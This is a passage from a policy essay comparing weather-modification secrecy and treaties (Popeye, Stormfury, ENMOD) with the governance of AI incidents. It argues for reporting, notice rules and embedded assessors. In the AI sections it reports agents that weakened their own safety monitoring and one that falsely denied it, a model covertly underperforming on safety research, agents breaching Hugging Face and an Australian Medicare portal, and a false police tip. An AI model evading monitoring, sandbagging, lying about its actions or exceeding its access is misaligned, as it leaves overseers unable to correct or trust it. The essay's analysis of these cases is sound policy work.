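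### What the secrecy did

An open programme would have drawn critics who asked for a control group. The Air Force could easily have provided one, for instance by choosing at random which river basins to leave unseeded each week and comparing the traffic on their roads. It flew more than twenty times as many sorties as Wyoming's randomised trial had usable cases, yet it could not tell whether they had worked, because nobody outside the operation could ask for better evidence. The president's science advisers had raised doubts in 1966, but they had data from only the 56 test clouds.

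Outsiders also could not check the claim that seeding was safe, because they did not know where the planes had been. Intelligence analysts had concluded that it posed no significant danger to villagers, who were used to heavy rain, lived in houses on stilts and mostly owned small boats. Anderson's report of flooded villages and the nine inches of rain that fell on the Special Forces camp suggested otherwise.

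Secrecy also kept possible opponents out of the decision. Thailand could have refused the use of its base, and Congress could have refused the money. Both might have agreed, since the operation cost $3.6 million a year, very little compared with the war, and Doolin thought it more humane to stop an enemy with rain than with bombs. But Congress was hostile once it learned of the operation. In July 1973 the Senate voted by a large majority for a treaty against weather weapons, a step towards the 1977 convention.

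The longest-lasting effect was suspicion. At the hearing the senators asked about rain, typhoons, earthquakes, Cuba and the melting of Greenland's ice. Pell asked whether seeding had caused severe floods in North Vietnam. Doolin said it had not, and he was probably right, since the missions over the North had ended in 1968, but by then official denials had little credibility. The witnesses also said that, to the best of their knowledge, Popeye was the only classified weather modification operation of the previous ten years. But Harper mentions a secret American seeding project in India in 1967. The witnesses may not have known about it, as Doolin had not known about Popeye.

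Civilian rainmakers inherited the distrust because they used much the same materials and some of the same scientists. The *New York Times* story about Popeye appeared less than four weeks after the Rapid City flood, which followed a government seeding experiment. *Perception-vs-Reality* (Reade, 2024) argues that newspapers, books and websites still get Popeye wrong so often that the story verges on myth. It's hard to say how much of today's distrust comes from Popeye. But a person who suspects a seeding company of causing a flood can point to a real case in which the government seeded clouds for years and denied it.

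### The Weather Modification Reporting Act

Congress passed *Public Law 92-205*, now known as the Weather Modification Reporting Act (dated 1972 in the U.S. Code), in December 1971, while the Pentagon was still putting off questions about Operation Popeye. The act forbids anyone to carry out or attempt weather modification in the United States without reporting it to the Secretary of Commerce, who can require reports before, during and after the work. Under the rules that followed, operators must file a first report at least ten days before starting and a final one after finishing. The reports cover details such as the location, dates and amount of seeding material.

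The reporting duty applies to individuals, companies, associations, and state and local governments. It does not apply to federal employees, agents or contractors when they are working solely for the federal government. Popeye was exempt both because the Air Force flew it and because it took place abroad. The Rapid City seeders were federal contractors, so the law would not have required a report from them either.

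The act also covers only activities meant to change the atmosphere, so a factory whose smoke accidentally alters the rain has nothing to report. The act requires only reporting. The government can warn an operator that a project might endanger people or property, but the operator can still proceed. According to the rule text on the website Weather Modification History, such a warning does not count as disapproval, nor does silence count as approval.

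The law still helped when people blamed Rainmaker for the Texas flood of 2025, because routine public reports made it harder to believe that the company had been working in secret. A law of this kind helps honest private operators most, and it leaves the most powerful operator in the country free to stay silent.

### Incidents inside AI companies

Outsiders can see as little of AI developers' internal deployments as they could of Popeye. The leading developers use stronger models than the ones they sell. In October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins*, an unreleased Claude model solved a 26-year-old puzzle about the origin of the numbers behind a US encryption standard. The public learned what the model could do because Anthropic chose to publish the result.

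California has the nearest equivalent to the weather act. Under a law signed in September 2025, large developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The definition is narrow and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Weather modification reports are open to the public, but these incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

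Most of what the public knows about smaller incidents comes from the companies. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). A few days later it described two more, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One then falsely denied doing so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

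If the Pentagon had published its operations in this way, Congress would have known about the seeding over North Vietnam years before Laird denied it. Voluntary publication would have exposed the false testimony and probably prevented the ten months of useless letters. It would have been less effective against the secrecy itself, because under this approach the company decides which cases to publish and outsiders cannot count the ones it leaves out.

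Publishing also creates legal risk, because plaintiffs and regulators can use each case. OpenAI already faces California's suit over the break-in at Hugging Face, and *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from both companies. A developer that investigates its agents less will find fewer incidents and may look safer than one that searches carefully. A legal duty to report would narrow the gap between developers that publish willingly and those that don't, but it would not make any developer investigate more thoroughly.

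The false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent to the Philadelphia police in July 2026 shows why it matters to look for incidents. The model submitted it through a police website about unsolved murders, and it did little harm because the police system marked it as spam. But Anthropic took about two months to find and report the tip, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Australia's government waited about as long or longer to hear that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its data portals. When Anthropic published its findings on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, it also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

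Anthropic told the police, though only after the event, whereas the United States never told Thailand about Popeye. The people who ran Popeye knew from the first day what their planes were doing and kept it from others, while Anthropic was late apparently because it did not know what its own model had done. California's 15-day reporting deadline would not have helped, even if the law had covered the tip, because it starts only when the company discovers an incident.

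Laird's case is a closer match if his letter was honest. He ran the department that had done the seeding, and he gave Congress a wrong answer because nobody had told him about it. The head of an AI company may be in the same position if its agents give false accounts of their work and its monitors miss them. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had underperformed on some safety research without disclosing it, and that the company's monitors mostly missed this. A company head's sincere denial is therefore weak evidence unless somebody has checked the underlying records.

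### Assessors with a desk at the company

Embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company for long periods, check those records. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the evaluator METR access much like an employee's. It compared them to resident bank examiners, government inspectors who work permanently inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

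OpenAI followed in November with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

Assessors like these would have caught most of what went wrong inside Popeye. They could have asked why crews were grading their own cartridges and why nobody had kept a control group. They might also have seen through the ordinary flight logs, which contained accurate weather reports from weather planes. An assessor who could also see supply orders would have wondered why those planes needed thousands of silver iodide cartridges. When Laird told the Senate in 1972 that nothing had happened over North Vietnam, the assessors could have said publicly that this was wrong.

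Whether the assessor could have done so depends on the redactions. If a company removes a customer's name or the details of a software flaw, the finding is still clear. But the Pentagon treated Popeye's existence as secret and classified even Laird's correction. A company that took the same view could redact a whole project. Anthropic's limit to "narrow" redactions is the better protection, provided METR can object publicly when a redaction is too broad. OpenAI's right to redact confidential information could cover much more, depending on who decides what is confidential.

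The agreed scope is a similar weak point. Pollack's panel failed because it was not allowed to know what was happening in Southeast Asia, and it reached no conclusions that could have alerted anyone. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had a milder version of this problem, because OpenAI excluded the later intrusions into its own systems. An assessor can at least publish the limits of its scope, as METR did, so that readers know what it did not examine.

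Bank examiners have access by law, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't revoke it. METR depends on the companies it assesses, which could end its access or decline to renew it and would probably suffer only embarrassment. Assessors also have no power over governments. If a company supplied a model for a classified military operation, an assessor without clearance would be no better placed than Doolin was, and the operation could go on for years.

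None of these arrangements gives outsiders a say before a company deploys a model. Even the six assessors at Anthropic, who have the fullest access, are there to observe and report. A good assessor in 1967 might have revealed Operation Popeye within months instead of four years, but the first planes would still have left Thailand before the Thai government heard anything.

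## Notice and consultation between governments

Prior notice means telling affected states about an activity before it starts, without necessarily giving them a veto. Until the mid-1970s, no agreement required governments to notify each other of weather modification. A country that suspected its neighbour of interfering with its rain could rely only on rumours, newspapers and the neighbour's denials.

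### Objections to hurricane seeding

Project Stormfury, the American programme to weaken hurricanes, operated over seas shared with other countries. Cuba accused the United States of turning hurricanes into weapons. Mexico, which gets part of its rain from tropical storms, blamed the seeding for drought. In 1980 Mexican officials complained again, saying American planes had steered a hurricane away from their coast, although the United States had not seeded one since 1971. American scientists still flew into hurricanes to measure them, and nobody on the ground can tell a measurement flight from a seeding flight.

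Hurricane Betsy had shown how easily such beliefs form. The project had scheduled Betsy for seeding on 1 September 1965. Overnight the storm turned south, out of the permitted area, so the crews flew their routes as a rehearsal and released no silver iodide. Neither the project nor the Weather Bureau told the press about the change. Betsy then hit southern Florida and Louisiana, where it killed more than 80 people and did $1.4 billion of damage, and many Americans concluded that seeding had caused its unusual path. Officials later explained that the planes had seeded nothing, but some people still doubted them, and Cubans had even less reason to believe a denial from Washington.

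As a safeguard, the project seeded a storm only if its chance of reaching land within a day was below a set limit. American scientists chose that limit for every coast in range without asking the people who lived there.

Project staff estimated that they could seed about six typhoons a year in the western Pacific from Guam and Okinawa, compared with about two hurricanes a year in the Atlantic. American officials proposed the idea to Asian governments at a meeting in Manila in December 1965. Taiwan, Hong Kong, South Korea, Laos, the Philippines, Vietnam and Thailand were in favour, and only Japan objected. Its delegates argued that nobody fully understood the theory and nobody had settled who would pay for unexpected damage. They also argued that seeding might change the typhoons' tracks and the rainfall Japan needed for its water supply, and that ordinary engineering could deal with the floods.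 The Americans did not go ahead, although they could have flown from Guam, their own territory, over international waters.

Japanese scientists later became more interested, partly because they had no weather research aircraft and hoped to use American ones. In 1971 Japan told the region's typhoon committee that it would support the experiments if the affected countries consented. American negotiators then sought consent from each government but never got all they needed. By 1975 opposition from Japan and China had ended the plan. The Americans had begun by consulting eight delegations at the Manila meeting. Taiwan attended, but the People's Republic of China, the largest country in the typhoons' path, had no seat.

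No treaty gave Japan or China a veto over the experiments, but their objections were enough to stop them, partly because the Americans had little to lose. Typhoons rarely threaten the United States, and the experiments were research. They would probably have harmed nobody, since NOAA later concluded that hurricane seeding had little prospect of working. Without the objections, the scientists might have discovered this years earlier, because seeding six typhoons in one year would have exceeded the number of storms the project seeded in the Atlantic in its whole existence.

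### Accusations about stolen rain

Similar disputes arose within the United States. Washington State began emergency cloud seeding during the drought of 1977. Idaho, which lies downwind, was also short of water, and its attorney general accused Washington of "cloud rustling" and threatened to sue, but the dispute never led to a ruling on who owned the rain. The Weather Modification Reporting Act covers state governments, so Washington had to report its plans to the Secretary of Commerce, but it did not have to tell Idaho.

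States that share a river have found it easier to agree on cloud seeding. Water agencies in Arizona, California and Nevada help pay for seeding in the mountains of Colorado, Utah and Wyoming, because the extra snowmelt flows down the Colorado River to them. Idaho, by contrast, could expect only whatever rain was left after Washington seeded its clouds.

Iran's 2018 complaint shows what happens when two governments don't talk at all. Brigadier General Gholam Reza Jalali, the head of Iran's civil defence organisation, accused Israel and another country of preventing Iranian clouds from raining. His evidence was a survey that found snow on high mountains from Afghanistan to the Mediterranean, but not in Iran. The head of forecasting at Iran's weather service replied that no country can steal clouds or snow. Israel was in fact seeding clouds at the time, in a randomised trial in the north of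 the country that eventually found a rainfall increase of about 2%, too small to distinguish from zero. If Israel had sent Iran a list of its flights, Iranian meteorologists could have checked it against the weather. The general might not have believed the list, but his colleagues would have had stronger evidence to answer him with than physics alone.

China's Tianhe, or "Sky River", project, which planners first raised in 2016, aims to intercept moisture over the Tibetan Plateau and redirect it. Razdan reports that after floods hit the Indian state of Assam in 2018, the state's finance minister, Himanta Biswa Sarma, warned of "huge ramifications" if China introduced the system. The project has also drawn criticism inside China. It was still only a plan at the time, so it could not have caused the floods, but India had no official account of what China intended, how far the project had got,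 or what effects China expected downwind.

An agreement to share information may not be enough. China had agreed to send India flood-season data on the water level of the Brahmaputra, which flows from Tibet into Assam. In 2017, while the two armies faced each other at Doklam in the Himalayas, India did not receive the data. China said the cause was work on its measuring stations, and it resumed sending the data in 2018. India therefore lacked the information in the year when it had most reason to suspect China's motives.

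### What the United States and Canada agreed

In March 1975 the United States and Canada signed an agreement to exchange information about weather modification. It covers any activity within 200 miles of their border, and any activity further away that one of the governments thinks may significantly affect the atmosphere over the other country. Each country already had a law that required private operators to report to a national office, NOAA in the United States and the weather service in Canada. Under the agreement, each office sends the reports it receives to the other, normally within five working days and if possible before the activity begins.

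The two governments accepted a stricter duty for their own operations. Each must notify the other before an operation starts, as far ahead as it can, but in an emergency such as a forest fire it may seed at once and explain afterwards. The agreement covers federal operations, which the Reporting Act exempts, so the United States must tell Canada about federal seeding near the border that the American public might never learn of.

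Either government can ask for consultations about a particular project, by telephone if the matter is urgent, and the other must respond promptly. Neither government can forbid the other's projects. The agreement also does not address liability, so a government does not admit responsibility for damage by sending a notice. Governments would send fewer and vaguer notices if they feared the notices might be used as evidence against them.

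The exchange of reports became routine, and neither country seems ever to have used the consultation article in a serious dispute. The agreement may have prevented disputes, or there may have been little to dispute. The two countries are close allies, seeding near the border has been modest, and plains farmers in both countries have wanted protection from hail. The agreement would have had a real test if Canada had objected to a project that an American state badly wanted.

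### The 1980 provisions

The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization tried to write something similar for the whole world. Their experts drafted provisions for cooperation between states, which the programme's governing council adopted in April 1980. The provisions recommend that a state give timely notice to all concerned states, and to the World Meteorological Organization, before any weather modification likely to have effects outside its territory. The state should also consult the other states, assess the environmental effects beforehand, and avoid damaging other countries' environments.

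The provisions are not binding and give nobody a right to object. Governments seem to have hardly used them. For some years the World Meteorological Organization published a register of national projects, but it relied on voluntary reports from governments. ENMOD, the 1977 treaty, has a binding consultation procedure, but the treaty concerns hostile use.

The provisions are voluntary, and they ask a state to give notice only if effects abroad are likely, a judgement they leave to the state that wants to seed. Scientists know least about the effects of seeding outside the target area, so a government can honestly conclude that none are likely and tell nobody. China could say this about Sky River today. The agreement with Canada mostly avoids this problem by using distance as the trigger. It covers an operator 150 miles from the border whether or not anyone thinks the silver iodide will cross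 it.

### Budyko's rule of consent

The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko wanted much more than notice. Because any large change in the climate would affect nations differently, he insisted that projects go ahead only with the approval of international organisations and "the consent of all interested countries". According to the American Institute of Physics, the Soviet government knew that cooling a region with sulphates could be a geopolitical weapon, and it funded Budyko to lead a large study of the possibilities. His rule was therefore a public position, and we cannot infer from it what Soviet leaders would have done with a method that worked.

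His rule creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic government decides for everyone. Suppose a cooling scheme really would benefit every country, and each of 190 governments has only a 1% chance of wrongly concluding otherwise. The chance that at least one refuses is 85%. This understates the problem, since it assumes that no government refuses in order to extract a concession or annoy a rival. In practice, requiring everyone's consent to global cooling bans it, just as Japan's similar condition turned out to ban typhoon seeding.

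Budyko might have been content with a veto that nearly always blocks such schemes. He had warned that scientists could not predict their consequences, and if the schemes are probably harmful, the veto is a good rule. But a government that has decided to go ahead would gain nothing by asking for consent, because it knows the others would refuse. It has less reason to stay silent if it must give notice but the others cannot veto its plan.

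### Rehearsing the negotiations

Nobody has negotiated rules for deploying solar geoengineering, but researchers have recently role-played such negotiations. The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the project as part of a £56.8 million programme on cooling the climate. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, leads the project with university partners and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

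The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) describes four situations that governments might face in 2036, drawing on more than 100 interviews and on workshops with another 130 people. In one, a company prepares a large outdoor test. In a second, one country accuses another of preparing to alter the atmosphere, and nobody can find out whether it is true. The accusation resembles the one Iran made in 2018, except that the technology might be able to do what is alleged.

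ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) reports on three two-day crisis simulations led by Danielle Young of the University of Leeds. Thirty-five academics, campaigners and policy specialists from several countries played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines. None of the three groups agreed on a framework for governing the technology. Competition between states and the defence of sovereignty drove the talks, rather than concern about the climate.

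The players often ignored the scientific representatives, especially early on, and unchecked false claims hindered agreement. Players also disagreed about where research ends and deployment begins, which those representing states found useful because it let them protect experiments at home while still discussing limits on deployment. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves could not take part on equal terms.

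These results need some caution because the thirty-five players were not acting as diplomats do, with careers and instructions to consider and years to spend on a text. A conference abstract that appears to describe the same exercises, *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), explains that the organisers deliberately did not steer players towards a solution because they wanted to find where governance would break down. Möller and Young had also argued that April, in *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering* (2026), that rivalry should be the starting assumption and that states may pursue the technology for power rather than for the climate. Rivalry is a likely result when a simulation starts with rival states and red lines.

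The finding about scientific advice is harder to dismiss because the same thing has happened outside simulations. Möller and Young cite the Covid pandemic, when governments picked the experts who supported what they already wanted to do. The Manila meeting in 1965 is a partial counterexample, since one of Japan's objections was scientific and correct. But Japan's worries about water and compensation would have been reason enough to object.

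Sovereignty can also be an argument for acting alone. *Weather sovereignty* (Kelkar, 2026) describes Americans in policy debates who say the United States cannot leave the ability to modify the climate to its rivals. They claim a right to possess the technology, whereas Idaho in 1977 claimed a right to be left alone by its neighbour's technology. A notice rule suits both claims because it leaves each state free to decide and only prevents it from surprising others.

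The Centre for Future Generations concludes from its scenarios that independent monitoring of who is doing what in the atmosphere is useful to a government whatever it thinks of solar geoengineering. Such monitoring would also encourage states to give notice, because they are more likely to announce an operation that others would detect anyway.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

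An agreement like the one between the United States and Canada would not have helped much, because it covers only planned activities. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident is a better model. In April 1986 the Soviet government did not disclose the explosion at Chernobyl until Swedish instruments detected the radiation two days later. Within five months governments adopted the convention, which requires a state to notify others immediately if an accident on its territory may send dangerous radiation across a border. It covers both private and government plants.

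AI has no such convention. Most data breach laws require the organisation that held the data to give notice, but it may not know that anyone has broken in, while the owner of the intruding agent has the logs. California's law on AI incidents defines them so narrowly that the Medicare breach would probably not qualify. The law lets state officials pass reports to the federal government but does not require anybody to tell a foreign government.

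The European Union comes closest to a cross-border duty to give notice. Under its AI Act, a developer anywhere in the world that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must notify the European Commission if the model meets the threshold for "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets the threshold if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must give notice within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold, which can be months before release. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay. The developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, though the Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model.

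The threshold works like the 200 miles in the Canadian agreement. It is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can't avoid giving notice by predicting that the model will be harmless. But the duty protects only countries with a market that developers don't want to lose. Australia could pass a similar law, but a small country could not expect a company to comply if leaving the market were cheaper. Britain has relied on voluntary agreements with companies, under which its AI Security Institute has tested several American models before release.

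### A notice rule for AI

A workable rule would need to cover both planned acts and accidents. For planned acts, the trigger should be something a developer can measure, such as the computing power used in training or a score on a test of hacking ability. The rule should apply when the developer starts using the model internally, not just when it sells the model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test, so a rule tied to release would not have covered them. Companies could also avoid such a rule by calling almost anything research, as players did in the British simulations.

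The notice could be short. It would name the model and the date, describe the dangerous abilities found in testing, state whether the developer planned to publish the weights, and give a contact who could answer questions at any hour. For an accident, it would give the time, the systems affected and what the agent did there. Like the Canadian agreement, the rule should let the other government demand prompt consultation, make an exception for emergencies, and provide that a notice is not an admission of liability. The liability provision matters more for AI than it did for rainmaking, since plaintiffs are already using companies' own disclosures against them.

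Speed is only a limited obstacle to giving notice of planned acts. Training a leading model takes months and testing takes weeks, so a developer could give 30 days' notice by sending it when testing begins. If the developer had to delay deployment instead, how much it lost would depend on its lead over competitors. A company six months ahead that held a model back for a month would lose a sixth of its lead, and one three weeks ahead would lose all of it. The second company would probably break the rule or lobby against it, unless its competitors had to wait too.

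Accidents happen much faster. The agents went from finding Hugging Face credentials to running commands on the company's servers in about a day and a half, too quickly for any government to have consulted anyone. Notice the next morning would still have let other organisations change their passwords and look for intruders, but after three months they can do little except protest. Developers would also need a duty to monitor what their agents do on other people's systems, so that they learn of accidents quickly.

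Secrecy is the harder problem, because warning another government that a model can find flaws in a certain kind of software also tells that government's spies where to look. If 190 governments were warned and each had an independent 1% chance of leaking the warning, the chance of a leak would be about 85%. A developer could tell only a few trusted governments, but then the countries that most need warning would be left to find out for themselves, as China was in 1965. For the flaws themselves, the computer security industry already has a better custom. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and commonly allows about 90 days for a repair before publishing the details. The warning then goes to the one party able to fix the problem, whatever country it is in.

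Rival governments can exchange notices when the content is narrow enough. Since 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, have notified each other at least 24 hours before test launches of long-range ballistic missiles, giving the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The notice reveals little about the missile, and the launching country does not need the other's permission. It also helps keep a test from being mistaken for an attack. When Russia suspended its last nuclear arms treaty with the United States in 2023, it said it would keep sending the launch notices.

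A similar pact between the United States and China could cover the developers of nearly all the strongest models. Each government would first have to know what its own companies were doing, as NOAA knew about American cloud seeders because the law required them to report. The pact could also cover the release of a model's weights, but only until they are published. After that, people in any country could modify and use the model, and their governments would have little or nothing to report.

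## The 1977 treaty against hostile environmental modification

A government that has given notice of an operation can still go ahead with it. Only one worldwide treaty, ENMOD, forbids some weather modification outright. It bans hostile use, meaning use intended to destroy, damage or injure another state. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a joint text in little more than a year, during the Cold War. American records suggest that the talks moved quickly because officials in Washington thought they were giving up almost nothing, so the treaty may be a less encouraging precedent for AI than it looks.

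### Two rival drafts

In July 1972, the month of the last Popeye mission, the US government renounced hostile use of climate modification, even if the techniques later proved feasible. The promise, recorded in the Federation of American Scientists' summary *Environmental Modification Convention*, did not cover weather modification, so it would not have ruled out Popeye.

Senator Pell's resolution, which the Senate adopted in July 1973, called for a treaty against using any environmental modification technique as a weapon of war. A text put before a House committee (available on govinfo, a government archive) would also have ended research and experiments for that purpose.

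Herman Pollack of the State Department had testified against an earlier version of Pell's resolution, arguing that the technology was uncertain and nobody could verify compliance. By November 1973 he had changed his mind. He told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in *Action Memorandum From the Director of the Office of International Scientific and Technological Affairs* that the old position was probably no longer credible. That position ignored Pell's argument that governments should ban such weapons before anyone developed them, and it contradicted the department's own finding that physical limits made weather modification a poor weapon.

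At the Moscow summit in July 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold talks on hostile environmental modification. In August, before the talks had begun, the Soviet government surprised the Americans by taking the subject to the United Nations. According to Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant?* (2024), the Soviet draft treaty went much further than Washington wanted. It would have banned states from developing the techniques as well as using them. The forbidden acts included several that needed no new science, such as drying up rivers, flooding land and burning vegetation. The Soviet delegate also warned of melted ice caps and of sound fields that could make people mentally unstable.

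Kissinger admitted to colleagues that month that he was using the talks with Moscow "as a device to block discussion of this issue at the UN". A year later, on 21 August 1975, the two governments presented identical drafts to the disarmament conference in Geneva. The drafts dropped the ban on development and the low-technology examples. Jarose finds that American officials had already used some of the text's phrases, such as the Pentagon's "long-lasting, widespread or severe", in internal documents, but she says it is unclear how the two sides reached their compromise.

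Other governments then spent a year trying to improve the text. They got agreed definitions of its main terms but could not remove the requirement that effects be "widespread, long-lasting or severe", according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*, a history by the UN's disarmament office. The General Assembly approved the treaty on 10 December 1976 by 96 votes to 8, with 30 abstentions. It opened for signature in May 1977 and took effect in October 1978. The US Senate approved it in 1979 by 98 to 0.

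### What Washington thought it was giving up

In 1974, American officials had considered whether to refuse any limits, ban only hostile techniques with long-lasting, widespread or severe effects, or ban all hostile use. The State Department and the arms control agency wanted to ban all hostile use. The Pentagon's civilian leaders wanted the partial ban because it would leave them free to make rain and fog on a battlefield. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no limits but found the partial ban acceptable. According to *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Nixon*, they thought this ban would do "no serious damage to our military posture".

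The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Senior Review Group Meeting* records a discussion of the options by senior officials at the White House on 28 August. Kissinger kept asking what the partial ban would prohibit. Robert Ellsworth of the Pentagon named earthquakes and tidal waves, and added that the United States lacked the technology for most of the list. When a State Department official insisted that it could cause earthquakes, Robert Miller of the arms control agency replied that this would work only if the enemy moved onto the fault first. Kissinger concluded that the practical differences between a partial and a full ban were "really quite negligible".

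In a study earlier that year, the Pentagon was hardly more enthusiastic about the weapons. It judged the state of the art "minimal" even for fog and rain, the best-understood cases, and its only two operational programmes cleared fog. It thought climate modification had limited military use because nobody could predict how large the effect would be and the enemy would probably notice. But it insisted on continued research, in case another country found something that worked.

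The better argument for the partial ban was that compliance would be easier to check. A government would notice a man-made tidal wave but might never know that an enemy had seeded a cloud. Guhin, in *Memorandum From Michael Guhin of the National Security Council Staff*, thought the military case for keeping battlefield rainmaking was "not very strong", but he still recommended the partial ban as the opening position, partly for this reason.

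Kissinger warned in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger) to President Ford* that critics of the partial ban would accuse the government of proposing to ban everything "except the things we know how to do and have done". He expected this embarrassing argument to be manageable, and left room to accept a full ban later if the Soviets asked for one. Ford agreed, and Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 277* made the partial ban the American position.

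These records cover only the American side. William Clements, the deputy secretary of defence, complained at the August meeting that he did not know what the Soviets could do or why they wanted an agreement. Kissinger thought they probably wanted something to sign at the summit, or feared that American technology was ahead and hoped to learn about it. He could not rule out that they had made a discovery and wanted to stop the Americans from making it too. The Soviet Union had at least asked for a ban on development, and it would have given up more under such a ban if it had a promising programme and intended to comply.

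### What the treaty forbids

ENMOD forbids member states from using environmental modification techniques as the means of destroying, damaging or injuring another member state. The ban applies only if the purpose is military or otherwise hostile and the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. An environmental modification technique is one that changes the earth or outer space by deliberately manipulating natural processes.

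The negotiators defined those three words in a set of agreed "Understandings", which accompany the treaty but are not part of it. The text is in FAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*.

| Word | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|
| Widespread | Covering an area on the scale of several hundred square kilometres |
| Long-lasting | Lasting for months, or about a season |
| Severe | Seriously or significantly disrupting or harming human life, natural and economic resources, or other assets |

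The treaty covers hostile environmental modification if its effects meet any one of three criteria: widespread, long-lasting or severe. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that also protects the environment in war, sets a much higher bar. It requires damage to be widespread, long-term and severe all at once, and its drafters understood "long-term" to mean a decade or more.

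The Understandings also list results that the negotiators agreed would always meet the treaty's threshold if a state caused them with hostile intent. These include earthquakes, tsunamis, changes in ocean currents or the ozone layer, changes in clouds or rainfall, and an upset in the "ecological balance" of a region. Ordinary damage from fighting does not count. The American negotiator, Joseph Martin, gave the examples of bomb craters and vehicle exhaust, which change the environment without anyone using that change as a weapon.

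A state breaks the treaty only if harm occurs, so it may study, build and test environmental modification techniques. The treaty protects only its members, because most negotiators thought countries would otherwise have no reason to join. So far, 78 have joined. Article III protects peaceful use and gives members the right to take part in exchanges of scientific information about it. The treaty covers private companies indirectly, by requiring each member state to prevent breaches by anyone under its jurisdiction.

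### Complaints that nobody has made

A member that suspects a violation can ask the UN Secretary-General to convene a committee of experts, and the Secretary-General must do so within a month. Any member may appoint an expert. The committee establishes facts and circulates a summary but cannot vote on matters of substance, so it could describe a dried-up river without ruling on who was to blame.

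A member that believes another has broken the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council and submit its evidence. The Council may investigate, and members must cooperate. If the Council decides that a violation has harmed a member or is likely to, the others must help that member if it asks. The treaty sets no penalty for violations. The United States, Russia and China, the states most able to wage environmental war, are all members, and each can use its Security Council veto to block action against itself.

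Jarose writes as though no formal complaint has yet been made. The treaty's members have also shown little interest in reviewing it. They held review conferences in 1984, when 35 states attended and reaffirmed their support, and in 1992. If ten years pass without a conference, the Secretary-General must ask the members whether they want one, and ten in favour are enough to call it. The International Committee of the Red Cross guide *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* reports that fewer than ten said yes in 2013.

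This quiet record could mean that ENMOD works as a deterrent, or that states have had no weapons of this kind worth using. The American documents favour the second explanation, because the Pentagon had concluded before the treaty existed that such weapons were not useful. ENMOD may still have made another operation like Popeye harder to approve, since several countries' military manuals now treat some environmental warfare as unlawful.

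### Popeye, a failed monsoon and herbicides

The table applies the treaty's test to three cases, assuming that all the states involved are members.

| Case | Hostile purpose? | Effects above the bar? | Harm to another member? | Forbidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operation like Popeye | Yes | Probably | Arguable | Probably |
| Solar geoengineering that dries a neighbour's monsoon | No | Yes | Yes | No |
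| Spraying herbicide over a region's forests in war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The Pentagon chose the treaty's wording to keep operations like Popeye legal, but partly failed. The agreed list includes hostile changes to clouds and rainfall. Popeye tried to lengthen the rainy season over southern Laos year after year, and one season is enough to count as long-lasting, though an American lawyer could argue that a half-hour shower doesn't change a weather pattern. In 1976, a Dutch delegate looked for hostile acts that the treaty would still allow and found only small ones, such as making or clearing fog and diverting a creek near a border.

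Proving harm would be harder. The seeding damaged roads in Laos, whose government had agreed to American attacks on them, but the United States wanted to hurt North Vietnam. Even the Pentagon's own files were not enough to separate the effect of seeding on North Vietnam's supply lorries from that of the monsoon.

Its peaceful purpose alone puts the geoengineering case outside ENMOD's prohibition. A government that cools the planet to protect its own harvests is not trying to injure anyone, even if rains fail in a neighbouring country and millions go hungry, and even if it continues after learning of the damage. The Understandings leave open whether other rules of international law would forbid such a programme, so the neighbour could rely on any such rules or on its right to an exchange of information. The same applies to China's Sky River project. India and China are both parties to ENMOD,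 so India could ask for a committee of experts to investigate, but it could not use the treaty to stop the project unless China meant to do harm.

Herbicides are the clearest case, although Pell's campaign was about rain. The United States had sprayed large areas of forest in Vietnam by a method much like crop dusting. In 1976 the British delegate asked whether ENMOD would prohibit such spraying. Martin answered that it would if the spraying upset the ecological balance of a region, because the effect would at least be widespread. The treaty's members confirmed this at their 1992 conference. The United States again gave up little, since in 1975 Ford had already renounced the first use of herbicides in war, except around American bases.

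### Is ENMOD a toothless tiger?

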